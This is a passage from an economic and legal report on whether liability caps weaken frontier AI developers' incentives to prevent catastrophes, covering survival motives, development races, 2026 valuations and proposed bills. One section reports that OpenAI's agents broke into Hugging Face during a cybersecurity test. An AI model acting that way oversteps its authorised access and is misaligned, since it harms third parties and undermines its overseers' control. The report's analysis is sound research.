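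A run like this would destroy nearly all of a company's franchise value, and the argument that liability caps barely matter depends on a loss that large. But depositors run because those who wait may not get their money back. A hospital that uses Merrow's models has no such reason to hurry. It can wait to see what caused the accident and whether a competitor's model is safer, as most of CrowdStrike's customers did after the outage. Merrow would be more exposed to a run if it depended on short-term loans, because its lenders, like depositors, would each want to be repaid first.

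## When the prospect of future profits makes a company less careful

In the bank model, owners who play safe keep their franchise, but at many companies caution doesn't guarantee this. A startup that spends heavily on safety may run out of money, and one that stops to run more tests may lose its market to a rival. When both caution and risk-taking can endanger future profits, a valuable franchise no longer gives owners a clear reason to be careful.

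### Two ways to fail

Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric modelled part of this problem in *Abatement, Care, and Compliance by Firms in Financial Distress* (2017). In their model, a company can fail because it can't pay damages after an accident, or because its profits are too low to keep it going. In either case, as Trout explains, the original owners lose all the company's future profits. Spending on care makes failure from an accident less likely but failure from low profits more likely. The survival motive, the wish to stay in business and collect future profits, can therefore make a company more or less careful.

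If damages are the main threat to a company, its owners may take more care than is best for society. Suppose Merrow could cause an accident that does $30 billion of harm, and that paying for it would bankrupt the company and cost its owners the whole $500 billion. With the same costs of care as before, the best level of spending would be about $110 million a year, but the owners would spend $391 million. Capping damages at $20 billion, which Merrow could pay from its own assets, would reduce their spending to $69 million if its customers stayed. That is below the best level, but the combined cost of care and expected harm would fall from $397 million a year to $219 million, close to the minimum of $210 million.

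This argument for a cap is valid but narrow. A company worth $500 billion can usually raise $30 billion, and its shareholders then keep the rest. The argument fails for a $1 trillion accident because the owners have less to lose than the public does.

If low profits are the main threat to a company's survival, the survival motive makes it less careful. Suppose every extra $100 million a year that Merrow spends on care adds 0.1 percentage points to its chance of running out of money. With $500 billion at stake, that added risk costs the owners $500 million on average. Each dollar spent on care therefore costs them six dollars, including the dollar itself. If an accident would cause $1,000 billion of harm, they would choose the following yearly accident probabilities.

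| | Finances secure | Finances tight |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.02% | 0.12% |
| Cap of 20, φ = 0.5 | 0.038% | 0.23% |
| Cap of 20, φ = 0 | 0.5% | 1% (no spending on care) |

Without a cap, tight finances make the accident six times as likely, but the cap still matters. If the accident destroys half of the franchise, the cap nearly doubles the probability in both columns. It adds about $1.1 billion a year to expected harm when money is tight and $185 million when it isn't.

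A more valuable franchise would help only to a limited extent, because it raises what the owners lose if the money runs out as well as what they lose in an accident. With finances this tight, the probability of an accident could not fall below 0.1 percent, however valuable Merrow became.

Evans and Gilpatric also found that care can fall below even the level that the standard judgment-proof model predicts. That model counts only Merrow's $20 billion of net book assets and predicts an accident probability of 0.5 percent. Even with a $480 billion franchise and no liability cap, Merrow would accept a higher probability than that if each $100 million spent on care raised its chance of running out of money by more than about 0.48 percentage points.

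Evans and Gilpatric make two assumptions that matter here. They had pollution in mind, so in their model care never wins customers. They also assume that profits have a single-peaked distribution, which means that one middling result is the most likely and results further from it are rarer. A healthy company is then unlikely to end the year close to failure, so spending a little more on care hardly threatens its survival. As its finances weaken, the point of failure moves closer to the most likely result, and the same spending is more likely to make it fail.

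In *Debt Matters*, Gilpatric and Butler had earlier used a similar assumption to explain why financial trouble makes some companies timid and others reckless. In their model, a company loses part of its future profits after a bad year, because lenders charge more, customers hesitate and restructuring debts is expensive. The numbers below are invented and describe a company whose future profits are worth 100.

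| This year's profit | −10 | −5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future profits kept | 10 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 90 |

If a company expects a profit of 5, earning 5 less would reduce the value of its future profits by 30, while earning 5 more would increase it by only 10, so the company avoids risk. A company that expects a loss of 5 seeks risk, because doing 5 better than expected would increase the value of its future profits by 30, while doing 5 worse would reduce it by only 10. Doubling the value of future profits doubles all of these amounts, which makes the healthy company more cautious but the struggling one more reckless.

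### Companies short of money

Companies in financial trouble tend to harm other people more. In *Down the Tubes*, Ohlrogge (2023) followed about 350 American companies that went bankrupt and had permits limiting what they could release into rivers and other public waters. He compared each of their plants with five similar plants whose owners did not go bankrupt.

As bankruptcy approached, the companies became about 50 percent more likely to exceed their limits than they had been four or more years before filing. Serious violations, in which a plant released at least twice the permitted amount, rose by about 75 percent in the two years before filing. After the companies filed, violations quickly returned to their earlier level.

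Cutting corners saved money immediately, while penalties were uncertain and usually small. Ohlrogge cites a survey of 97 chemical plants in which the average plant assigned a tenth of its staff to wastewater, though the median was only 3 percent. Inspectors visited the plants in Ohlrogge's own sample about once every 2.4 years. Unless prosecutors took up a case, the largest fine was roughly $300,000.

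Violations fell quickly after companies filed for bankruptcy, which would be surprising if bad management had caused both the pollution and the bankruptcies. The improvement lasted after companies left bankruptcy, so a judge's supervision doesn't seem to be the main reason for it. Where companies sold plants, the buyers tended to run them with fewer violations. This weakens the argument that a cap is needed to prevent a second accident, because bankruptcy gives the company new owners with something to lose. The danger is greatest if the old owners can delay filing.

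Other research points the same way:

- Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, found that American companies had more spills in years when their cash flow was low and in the years that followed. Spills did not predict low cash flow later, so the spills probably weren't causing the shortage. Two natural experiments, in which outside events changed how much money companies had, gave the same result.
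- Bellon and Boualam (2024), in *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling*, found that oil and gas companies polluted more intensively as their finances worsened.
- Nancy Rose (1990) found that less profitable airlines had worse safety records, even though passengers can choose another airline.
- Randall Filer and Devra Golbe (2003) studied workplace safety. Trout cites their work together with Rose's as evidence that companies with low operating margins have less safe products or more injuries among their workers.

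The evidence isn't unanimous. Golbe (1986) found no link between airlines' profits and their safety. Jonathan Feinstein (1989) found that nuclear plants did not break more safety rules as their owners' credit ratings fell. Ohlrogge suggests that compulsory insurance priced by risk may have kept the plants careful.

These studies support Evans and Gilpatric's prediction that weak finances reduce care, but not necessarily their explanation. A company close to bankruptcy usually has little franchise value left, so its owners may be careless because they have little to lose. It may also lack the money for repairs. Ohlrogge found that violations rose most at the companies with the least capital and the least cash, which fits both simpler explanations. A better test would compare companies that are equally short of cash but have different prospects. If the survival motive reduces care, those with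 the best prospects should be the least careful.

Because Evans and Gilpatric blame financial weakness, they prefer to make companies hold a minimum amount of assets, and they doubt that insurance would help much. Trout replies that this rule would bring a company closer to failure, since it would have to close if its assets fell below the minimum. Requiring a company to keep more money in reserve may therefore not make it safer from failure, even though having more money does.

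### A race for profits not yet won

Evans and Gilpatric acknowledge that a company that stakes everything on a new product doesn't fit the single-peaked assumption. Suppose a successful launch would earn $50 billion and a failed one would lose $30 billion. A company with reserves of $10 billion will fail if the launch does, and one with $60 billion will survive either way, so spending another $100 million on care doesn't affect whether either survives. But it could leave a company with reserves of just over $30 billion unable to survive a failed launch. Care can therefore fall and then rise again as a company gets richer.

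Such a company has more to fear from anything that makes the launch less likely to succeed, such as a delay. The following example, invented for this report, shows why a valuable franchise may not help. Several developers are competing for a market in which the winner's franchise will be worth F and the losers will get nothing. A disaster would destroy the whole franchise. If Merrow, one of the developers, postponed its model to test it further, the chance of a disaster would fall by one percentage point, but its chance of winning would fall by two.

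Waiting saves the owners 0.01F and costs them 0.02F. If F is $480 billion, they save $4.8 billion and lose $9.6 billion. Both amounts are proportional to F, so the owners never wait, however large F is. Even this comparison overstates the savings, because a disaster can destroy the franchise only if Merrow has won it. With an even chance of winning, waiting would save only about 0.005F.

Removing the cap on Merrow's liability wouldn't persuade its owners to wait either. Including the company's $20 billion of net book assets, a disaster can cost them at most $500 billion, so waiting reduces their expected loss by at most $5 billion. They would wait only if a disaster could cost them more than $960 billion, and it can't, because limited liability prevents shareholders from losing more than their stake in the company.

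A cap therefore makes no difference when waiting lowers the chance of winning by two percentage points, because the owners wouldn't wait even without the cap. In a less intense race, a cap can determine whether they wait. The table shows the largest fall in the chance of winning that the owners would accept to make a disaster one percentage point less likely.

| | Owners' loss in a disaster ($ billion) | Largest acceptable fall (percentage points) |
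|---|---|---|
| No cap | 500 | 1.04 |
| Cap of 20, φ = 0.95 | 476 | 0.99 |
| Cap of 20, φ = 0.5 | 260 | 0.54 |
| Cap of 20, φ = 0 | 20 | 0.04 |

If Merrow would lose 0.8 points by waiting, for example, it waits when there is no cap. With the cap, it waits only if a disaster would destroy more than about three-quarters of the franchise.

### What makes waiting worthwhile

Merrow's decision can reverse if its rivals also test their models thoroughly, because they then move more slowly and Merrow might lose only half a point from the same delay. Waiting would then save $4.8 billion and cost $2.4 billion. Careless rivals make waiting more expensive. They may also convince Merrow's founders that the world will be safer if Merrow gets there first, and each of the other developers can believe the same about itself.

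If every developer delays for the same length of time, Merrow's chance of winning doesn't change, but its profits arrive later. At a discount rate of 8 percent, a one-month delay costs about $3.1 billion and a three-month delay about $9.2 billion. Lowering the chance of a disaster by a full percentage point saves $4.8 billion, so the owners would support a joint delay of up to about seven weeks if it achieved that reduction.

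Each developer would still gain by secretly breaking the agreement. Trout adds that competition law and mistrust between rivals make such cooperation difficult. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, might become something like the nuclear industry's inspection system, but Trout thinks it is still very far from that.

When precautions cost money but don't delay work, a more valuable franchise again makes a company more careful. Suppose Merrow could make a disaster one percentage point less likely by spending $1 billion on security, without slowing its work. This would reduce the owners' expected loss by $4.8 billion, so they would pay for it. If the franchise were worth only $50 billion, the reduction would be $0.5 billion and they would refuse. A low cap could also matter a great deal. If damages were the owners' only loss, a $20 billion cap would shrink the reduction from $5 billion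 to $0.2 billion, and Merrow would not buy the security. In practice, it is hard to spend money on precautions without slowing the work, because engineers and computers testing one model can't be used to build the next.

Compulsory insurance would not make up for the cost of losing a race. If Merrow had $20 billion of cover, waiting would cut a fair premium by only $200 million. Trout argues more generally that fair premiums leave competitors with the same trade-off as before. Insurers could do more by refusing to cover an untested model or by paying for safety research themselves, since they don't mind which developer wins.

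### Leaders and laggards

Two developers considering the same delay can make different choices. Suppose one has a 90 percent chance of winning a $480 billion franchise and the other has a 5 percent chance. For each, waiting lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point and the chance of winning by half a percentage point.

| | Saved by waiting ($ billion) | Cost of waiting ($ billion) |
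|---|---|---|
| Leader | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Laggard | 0.2 | 2.4 |

The leader waits because it expects to own the franchise that a disaster would destroy. The laggard doesn't wait, because it has little to lose and could still win. But the leader won't wait in a close race either. If a rival catches up, the leader's chance of winning drops to 50 percent, and waiting would lower it by another two percentage points, then waiting would save the leader $2.4 billion but lose it $9.6 billion.

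Leading companies aren't always more cautious than their competitors. Trout draws on research in which an early lead makes it easier to stay ahead, so a short pause can set a company back by more than the length of the pause. In an industry where every company is short of money, a leader might also risk its whole business on a risky product, hoping to drive its competitors out of the market.

A laggard may also belong to a large company with other profitable businesses. Suppose those businesses are worth $2,000 billion and would keep their customers after an AI disaster. Without a cap, the parent would have to pay $1,000 billion in damages out of those businesses, so waiting would save it about $10 billion and the laggard would wait. With a $20 billion cap, waiting would save about $0.4 billion, and the laggard would go ahead. A cap matters far more to this company than to a startup whose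 only asset is its chance of winning, unless the parent has already put its AI work in a subsidiary that courts would treat as separate.

### Founders who underestimate the danger

All these comparisons assume that the people in charge know how likely a disaster is. If Merrow's founders think waiting would make a disaster only 0.2 percentage points less likely, when the true figure is 1 percentage point, the saving looks like $1 billion instead of $4.8 billion. Trout describes several common mistakes of this kind. People often treat a very small probability as zero. Optimists may know how often companies like theirs have accidents but believe their own is safer than average. Overconfident people overrate their skill or knowledge.

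Founders who treat the chance of a disaster as zero will ignore any penalty, capped or not, but those who merely underestimate it will still respond to penalties. If Merrow's founders think the danger is a fifth of its true size, they spend only enough on safety to hold the yearly risk at 0.1 percent instead of 0.02 percent. If the accident would destroy half of the franchise, a $20 billion cap nearly doubles that risk, to 0.19 percent.

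Competition makes mistakes in judging risk more dangerous through what economists call the winner's curse. The highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Similarly, the first developer to release a dangerous model is likely to be the one that most underestimated the danger.

Suppose five developers have equally powerful models, each with a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, and more testing would halve that chance. Their estimates of the risk without more testing are 0.4, 1, 2, 3 and 3.6 percent, which are right on average. If waiting to test would reduce each developer's chance of winning by 0.4 percentage points, the four with the higher estimates wait. The fifth releases its model because it thinks testing would remove only 0.2 points of risk. With more developers, the lowest estimate will probably be even lower.

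Good intentions don't solve this. In a similar problem, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse, many well-meaning people can each take a risky step alone, and the most optimistic of them may take it even if the rest are right to hold back.

Experience can correct a developer's risk estimates only for accidents that happen often. A developer soon learns how frequently its model gives customers wrong answers, but it may release many models without learning whether its estimate of a rare disaster was five times too low. Trout expects startups to be especially prone to error, because research finds that founders are unusually optimistic and tolerant of risk, and venture capital rewards companies that aim for enormous, rapid growth. That research covers entrepreneurs in general, so it doesn't show how badly any particular AI developer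 misjudges its risks.

### AI startups and the market for safety

Trout applies Evans and Gilpatric's model to AI startups that lose money while they grow. A startup that grows more slowly than it promised may lose its investors and have to close or sell to owners who will pursue growth more aggressively. Since founders probably fear these outcomes more than lawsuits, Trout concludes that the survival motive adds to the pressure of the race and leads startups to take even less care to prevent catastrophes.

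As evidence, Trout cites news reports from 2024 and 2025 that leading developers had rushed tests for dangerous abilities, or finished them only after releasing a model. OpenAI also disbanded a team that was working on how to control future AI systems more capable than people. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70 percent said that safety research should have a higher priority. These examples fit the theory, but they don't show that fear of going out of business was the cause. The survey also measures researchers' views of their whole field, so it is weak evidence of how developers with different finances behave.

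The main reply is that safety also attracts customers. AI models sometimes "hallucinate", or present invented claims as facts, which makes banks and other businesses reluctant to use them for important work. A developer that solved the problem would gain customers, so the race gives it a reason to try. In such cases, Evans and Gilpatric's assumption that care only costs money is wrong. Trout accepts this for ordinary product failures, and notes that companies selling very similar products may even spend too much on safety to take customers from each other.

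Some of this work should also help prevent catastrophes. A model that reliably stays within its instructions is less likely to delete a customer's files, and probably less likely to break into a stranger's computers. The overlap is smaller when the danger comes from users. Checks that stop a criminal from using a model to attack a power grid don't benefit an honest customer, who may prefer a rival's model that answers faster and refuses less often.

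## What frontier AI developers stand to lose

Merrow, the invented developer worth $500 billion, would be small by the standards of late 2026. Investors now value OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest companies that do little besides AI, at well over $1 trillion each, up from $300 billion and about $60 billion when Trout wrote in mid-2025. Owners with more to lose have more reason to be careful, but a cap also protects more of their money.

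### Values and balance sheets

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026. The offering, priced at $83 a share, raised more than $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, called it a record, which is true of the money initially raised.

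A company must publish its accounts before such a sale, and Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. The accounts showed revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026).

The loss has little to do with how the business is doing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that Anthropic had issued notes that investors could exchange for shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and accountants record that increase as a loss. Cash flow for the half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion, and Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

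The share sale brings that to about $212 billion. After an allowance for debts, a reasonable estimate of Anthropic's net book assets is $200 billion, so its franchise value is about $1.3 trillion.

OpenAI is still private and does not publish full accounts. It raised $11 billion in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

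The other leading American developers belong to larger companies. Google's parent, Alphabet, passed $4 trillion in market value in January 2026. Meta was worth slightly more than Anthropic in November. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February, in a deal that reportedly valued xAI at $250 billion and the rest of SpaceX at $1 trillion. In June, SpaceX raised $75 billion by selling shares to the public, and the total grew to $85.7 billion when the banks running the sale used their option to buy more.

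| $ billion | Value | Net book assets | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,500 (November 2026) | About 200 (estimate) | 16.8 (third quarter of 2026) | −80.7 (first half of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 1,250 (November 2026) | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Alphabet | 4,000 (January 2026) | 415 (end of 2025) | 403 (2025) | 132 (2025) |
| Meta | Just over 1,500 (November 2026) | 217 (end of 2025) | 201 (2025) | 60 (2025) |

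Alphabet and Meta had modest long-term debts at the end of 2025, of about $47 billion and $59 billion. Anthropic has a different kind of obligation, a promise to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power in the coming years, by Mowshowitz's count. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts a "$441 billion asterisk" on the company's success because of its commitments, so the total evidently depends on which contracts one counts.

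Most of these promises don't appear on a balance sheet as debts, but if a company cancels the contracts in Chapter 11, its suppliers can claim damages alongside the accident victims. If suppliers claimed the full $800 billion and victims claimed $1,000 billion, the victims would get 56 cents of every dollar available to the two groups. The suppliers would claim less than that, because they could rent the computers to somebody else.

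### What a trillion-dollar valuation assumes

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. That is a profit of about $1.8 billion, or $7.4 billion a year at that rate. Investors were valuing the company at around 200 times that annual profit because they expect profit to grow enormously.

As a rough calculation, suppose Anthropic reinvested everything it earned until 2036 and then paid out a steady profit forever. At a discount rate of 8 percent, that profit would have to be about $225 billion a year to justify a franchise value of $1.3 trillion today. Alphabet, one of the most profitable companies in history, earned $132 billion in 2025.

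By the same calculation, a disaster that delayed those profits by two years but didn't reduce them would destroy about 14 percent of Anthropic's franchise, so φ, the fraction destroyed, would be about 0.14. If Anthropic permanently lost half of its future customers, φ would be 0.5. For φ to reach 0.95, it would have to permanently lose nearly all of its future business.

Two features of AI companies make a high φ more likely than it was for BP or CrowdStrike. First, their computing costs are hard to cut quickly. If Anthropic's quarterly revenue fell by a fifth and its costs stayed the same, its profit of $1.8 billion would become a loss of $1.5 billion. It has enough cash to bear such losses for many years, but investors who had paid for rapid growth might not wait. Second, customers can change models easily. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to customers'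 dislike of several of its models and to a strong model from OpenAI. But those customers were reacting to the quality of the models, which harm to strangers would not reduce.

A valuation is also only a belief about future profits, on which investors disagree. On Anthropic's first day of trading, its shares opened at $111.50, rose to $114.99 and were around $95 by early afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The company's value passed $2 trillion and fell by more than $300 billion within hours, although no disaster had occurred. CBS News quotes a comment that the volatility was unsurprising because people had "wildly different opinions" about the company's future profits.

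The people who run a developer may not share the market's view of its future profits. Founders who think competition will eliminate most of those profits have much less to lose than the share price implies, unless they plan to sell soon. Founders who expect their models to transform the economy may think they have far more to lose, but they also have more to gain by building such models first.

### Caps of $20 billion and $200 billion

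If the estimates above are right, the formula used for Merrow also gives the owners' loss for a real company. For Anthropic, A is 200 and F is 1,300.

Nobody outside Alphabet can separate the value of its AI models from the value of its search engine and advertising, so this calculation assumes that the AI business accounts for $1,000 billion of Alphabet's franchise value, somewhat less than investors' valuation of OpenAI. φ is the fraction of that $1,000 billion that the accident destroys, and Alphabet's other businesses are assumed to keep their customers. The harm to third parties is again $1,000 billion. The percentages show how much of the uncapped loss each cap removes.

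| $ billion | φ | Loss without cap | Loss with cap of 20 | Loss with cap of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.1 | 1,130 | 150 (−87%) | 330 (−71%) |
| Anthropic | 0.5 | 1,500 | 670 (−55%) | 850 (−43%) |
| Anthropic | 0.95 | 1,500 | 1,255 (−16%) | 1,435 (−4%) |
| Alphabet | 0.1 | 1,100 | 120 (−89%) | 300 (−73%) |
| Alphabet | 0.5 | 1,500 | 520 (−65%) | 700 (−53%) |
| Alphabet | 0.95 | 1,950 | 970 (−50%) | 1,150 (−41%) |

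When φ is low, either cap removes most of the loss for both companies' owners. The companies differ when φ is high. If the accident destroys 95 percent of the franchise, a $200 billion cap hardly matters to Anthropic's owners, but it still saves Alphabet's owners two-fifths of their loss, because Alphabet would otherwise have paid victims out of its other businesses.

With Merrow's costs of care, the risk of an accident is inversely proportional to the owners' loss. At φ = 0.95, a cap of $20 billion would then raise the risk by about 20 percent at Anthropic and double it at Alphabet. At φ = 0.5, the risk would more than double at Anthropic and nearly triple at Alphabet.

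Anthropic's cash makes a cap of $20 billion harder to defend than it was for Merrow. Even if the accident destroyed the whole franchise, the company would still have about $200 billion in cash. The cap would keep $180 billion of that from the victims and reduce the owners' loss by 12 percent. A cap of $200 billion would reduce the loss by less than a tenth if φ, the share of the franchise the accident destroys, is above about 0.88.

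Hurricane Katrina was a smaller disaster, doing about $125 billion of damage. Anthropic could pay for that much harm from its cash, and a cap of $200 billion would change nothing because it is higher than the damage. A cap of $20 billion would remove 41 percent of the owners' loss if φ is 0.1, but only 14 percent if φ is 0.5.

### The rest of the conglomerate

How much Alphabet stands to lose depends on whether its other businesses would survive an AI disaster. Evidence from other industries suggests that most would. Most drivers kept buying fuel at BP's petrol stations during the Deepwater Horizon spill, even though the stations carried BP's name. YouTube viewers would have even less reason to stop watching if a criminal used a Google model to attack a power grid.

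However, the businesses are less separate than petrol stations and oil wells. Google increasingly uses its AI models to answer searches, and Meta uses AI to choose which posts and advertisements people see. A government order to switch off a company's models would damage those products too. Suppose the disaster also cost Alphabet a tenth of its other franchise value, or $260 billion. At φ = 0.95, a cap of $20 billion would still remove 44 percent of the owners' loss. It would remove less than a tenth only if the disaster destroyed more than 99 percent of Alphabet's total franchise value.

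Even uncapped damages would not close a conglomerate like Alphabet. A bill of $1 trillion is about seven and a half years of Alphabet's 2025 profit, or a quarter of its value, and the company could raise the money by selling shares. So the argument that a company would be ruined with or without a cap applies poorly to conglomerates. A cap would matter little to a conglomerate only if its AI work were already in a subsidiary that courts treated as separate.

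### Valuations after the incidents of 2026

No AI developer has yet caused a catastrophe, but three events in 2026 might have driven away investors or customers. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the break-in. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of Claude.

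OpenAI's valuation rose 47 percent after the break-in, from $852 billion in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, to $1.25 trillion in November. AI companies in general were becoming more valuable, so the increase alone doesn't show that the break-in was harmless.

Anthropic provides a rough comparison. It raised $65 billion in late May at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Excluding the new money each company raised in November, Anthropic's value had grown by 47 percent since May, and OpenAI's by about 45 percent since its March funding round. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's growth took longer and Anthropic may have gained customers who lost confidence in OpenAI.

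OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation was 11 to 17 percent below what it first sought, which was $1.4 trillion according to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, and $1.5 trillion according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI secures $11 billion as valuation falls below target*. If the break-in had caused the whole shortfall, φ would be between 0.1 and 0.2. That is probably too high, since the Milwaukee Sun attributes the lower price to cooling enthusiasm for AI companies generally, and sellers often ask for more than they expect to get.

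OpenAI has also postponed its initial public offering. In June it hoped to list as early as September at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic* (2026). By late October, observers expected the listing in 2027, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about Anthropic's filing. The break-in may have contributed to the delay, but investors had meanwhile bought shares at a higher valuation than OpenAI hoped for in June.

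OpenAI's latest valuation came ten days before California's lawsuit, so it is too early to measure the suit's effect. The suit did not scare investors away from the industry. Two days after it, Anthropic sold its shares above its proposed price range.

The Pentagon's decision had no visible effect on Anthropic's fundraising. In February, shortly before the designation, investors valued the company at $380 billion, and by the end of May they valued it at two and a half times as much. The dispute bears on whether governments could destroy a developer's franchise, although a dispute with one customer, even a very large one, is a poor model of a disaster. In June, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) described the government's power to shut the company down as a threat to its IPO. Five months later the IPO initially raised more than any before it, so investors either thought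 a shutdown unlikely or would have valued Anthropic even more highly without that threat.

This evidence suggests that φ is well below 0.5 for the kind of incident that has happened so far. It is much weaker evidence about a catastrophe, because the break-in killed nobody and did little damage compared with an oil spill. OpenAI's value is also known only when it raises money. Anthropic's shares now trade daily, so an event study could measure the effect of its next serious incident within days.

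### Founders, staff and the chance of a rescue

At most of these companies, a few people have more control than the shareholders. Anthropic has five classes of stock, and Mowshowitz concludes that a special Class F share will let its founders largely run the company for as long as they like. He also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect the company's mission. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half of those at Alphabet.

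Founders with this much control are hard to dismiss, so they can spend more on safety than other shareholders would like, or take risks that other shareholders would refuse. A liability cap also matters to them because capped damages would leave their control intact, whereas bankruptcy would usually end it. If founders value control more than money, uncapped liability may deter them more than the figures for shareholders imply.

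In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns that a catastrophic incident could harm the public and cause losses beyond what insurers can cover, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It also warns that more safety testing could weaken its competitive position. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic to be telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve AI, and that it won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Companies list every risk they can think of in these documents, partly to avoid lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers fear most, though they match the earlier model of a race.

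Decision-makers who sell shares have less to lose in a disaster, with or without a liability cap. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares, or 1.3 percent of the company at its $500 billion valuation. Those shares were probably a large part of some employees' wealth. Once Anthropic lists its shares and the usual waiting period ends, its staff will be able to sell whenever they choose.

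The prospect of a government rescue is harder to judge. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a government guarantee for loans to buy AI chips, then said OpenAI was not seeking one. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and argued that other developers would take a failed company's place. That argument is weaker when a disaster damages the whole industry than when a single company fails.

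Developers' commitments to buy computing power have since made their failure more expensive for others. If Anthropic stopped paying for $800 billion of computing power, its suppliers would be left with data centers they had built for it. Ehsan reports that OpenAI's lower valuation alone hurt two giant companies with ties to it. A government might therefore rescue a developer to protect its suppliers, or to keep its models out of foreign hands. Shareholders could still lose almost everything, as AIG's did in 2008, so the prospect of a rescue doesn't necessarily make a cap redundant.

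### Bills and proposed caps

As of early December 2026, no American law set a dollar limit on the damages an AI developer could owe, as one does for nuclear accidents. Lawmakers have mostly proposed either shielding developers from certain kinds of lawsuits or making them easier to sue.

The clearest proposal for a liability shield is the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025. It would protect developers from lawsuits over mistakes their models make while helping professionals such as doctors and lawyers, if the developers publish information about how the models work and where they fail. The bill contains no dollar figure. It concerns harm to a professional's clients, so it would do little to limit liability for an attack on a power grid.

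Other bills would extend liability:

- The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules. It would also restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability, such as those that protected CrowdStrike.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as the newsletter Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

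Since January 2026, a California law has barred developers from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. California and New York also require frontier developers to publish their safety protocols, but the fines, at most $1 million per violation in California, are tiny compared with the companies' values.

The European Union's old product liability rules let member countries cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products, as long as the cap was at least €70 million. The new rules, which cover software and AI systems, contain no such cap and apply to products sold from December 9, 2026.

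Large dollar caps for AI catastrophes therefore remain mostly an academic proposal. Trout's example of $200 billion is ten times the lower cap in the table above and about equal to Anthropic's net book assets. When Trout suggested it in 2024, no specialized AI developer was worth that much.

### Are the largest developers judgment-proof?

Three legal scholars have considered whether big developers could pay for a catastrophe. All three think some disasters would exceed any company's means, but they draw different conclusions.

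*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) argues that liability is already informally capped by each company's ability to pay. It cites Hurricane Katrina and an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and doubts that any AI company could cover damage on that scale. Valuations have since risen, and Anthropic alone could now pay for a disaster like Katrina. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta together are worth only about $8 trillion, so even their entire value would cover only about half the cost of another such pandemic.

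Friedman proposes making the rest of the industry pay whatever the responsible company can't. Safer companies would pay a smaller share, unlike American reactor owners, who split the bill equally. Officials would estimate each company's risk from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. Developers would then have a reason to inspect each other and share safety tools.

Whether this plan would work like a cap depends on when the other developers start paying. If they paid only after the responsible company had run out of money, its owners would lose as much as they do now. But Friedman also considers making the others pay sooner, because a bankrupt developer might be close to a safety breakthrough or might sell its technology to somebody less scrupulous. If they started paying after the first $20 billion, the responsible company's liability would effectively be capped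 at that amount. Unlike an ordinary cap, this plan would still compensate victims for damage above the limit, and it would give competitors good reason to watch the company closely. Friedman suggests treating their payments as loans that the company must repay, which would restore much of its own incentive to prevent harm.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan accepts that some harms would bankrupt even the richest developers and concludes that courts should ask whether the developer was negligent. In one example, a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1 percent risk of disaster, but the disaster would do $5 trillion of damage with the more profitable release and $1 trillion with the safer one. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable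 release. Under a negligence rule, choosing the safer release might convince a jury that the developer had taken proper care, and it would then owe nothing.

The result is different for a company worth $1.5 trillion whose customers would stay. Under strict liability, its expected loss is $10 billion with the safer release and $15 billion with the more dangerous one. Choosing the safer release therefore saves the company $5 billion in expected losses, although the benefit to society would be $40 billion. With a cap of $200 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion either way, so the company again has no financial incentive to choose the safer release.

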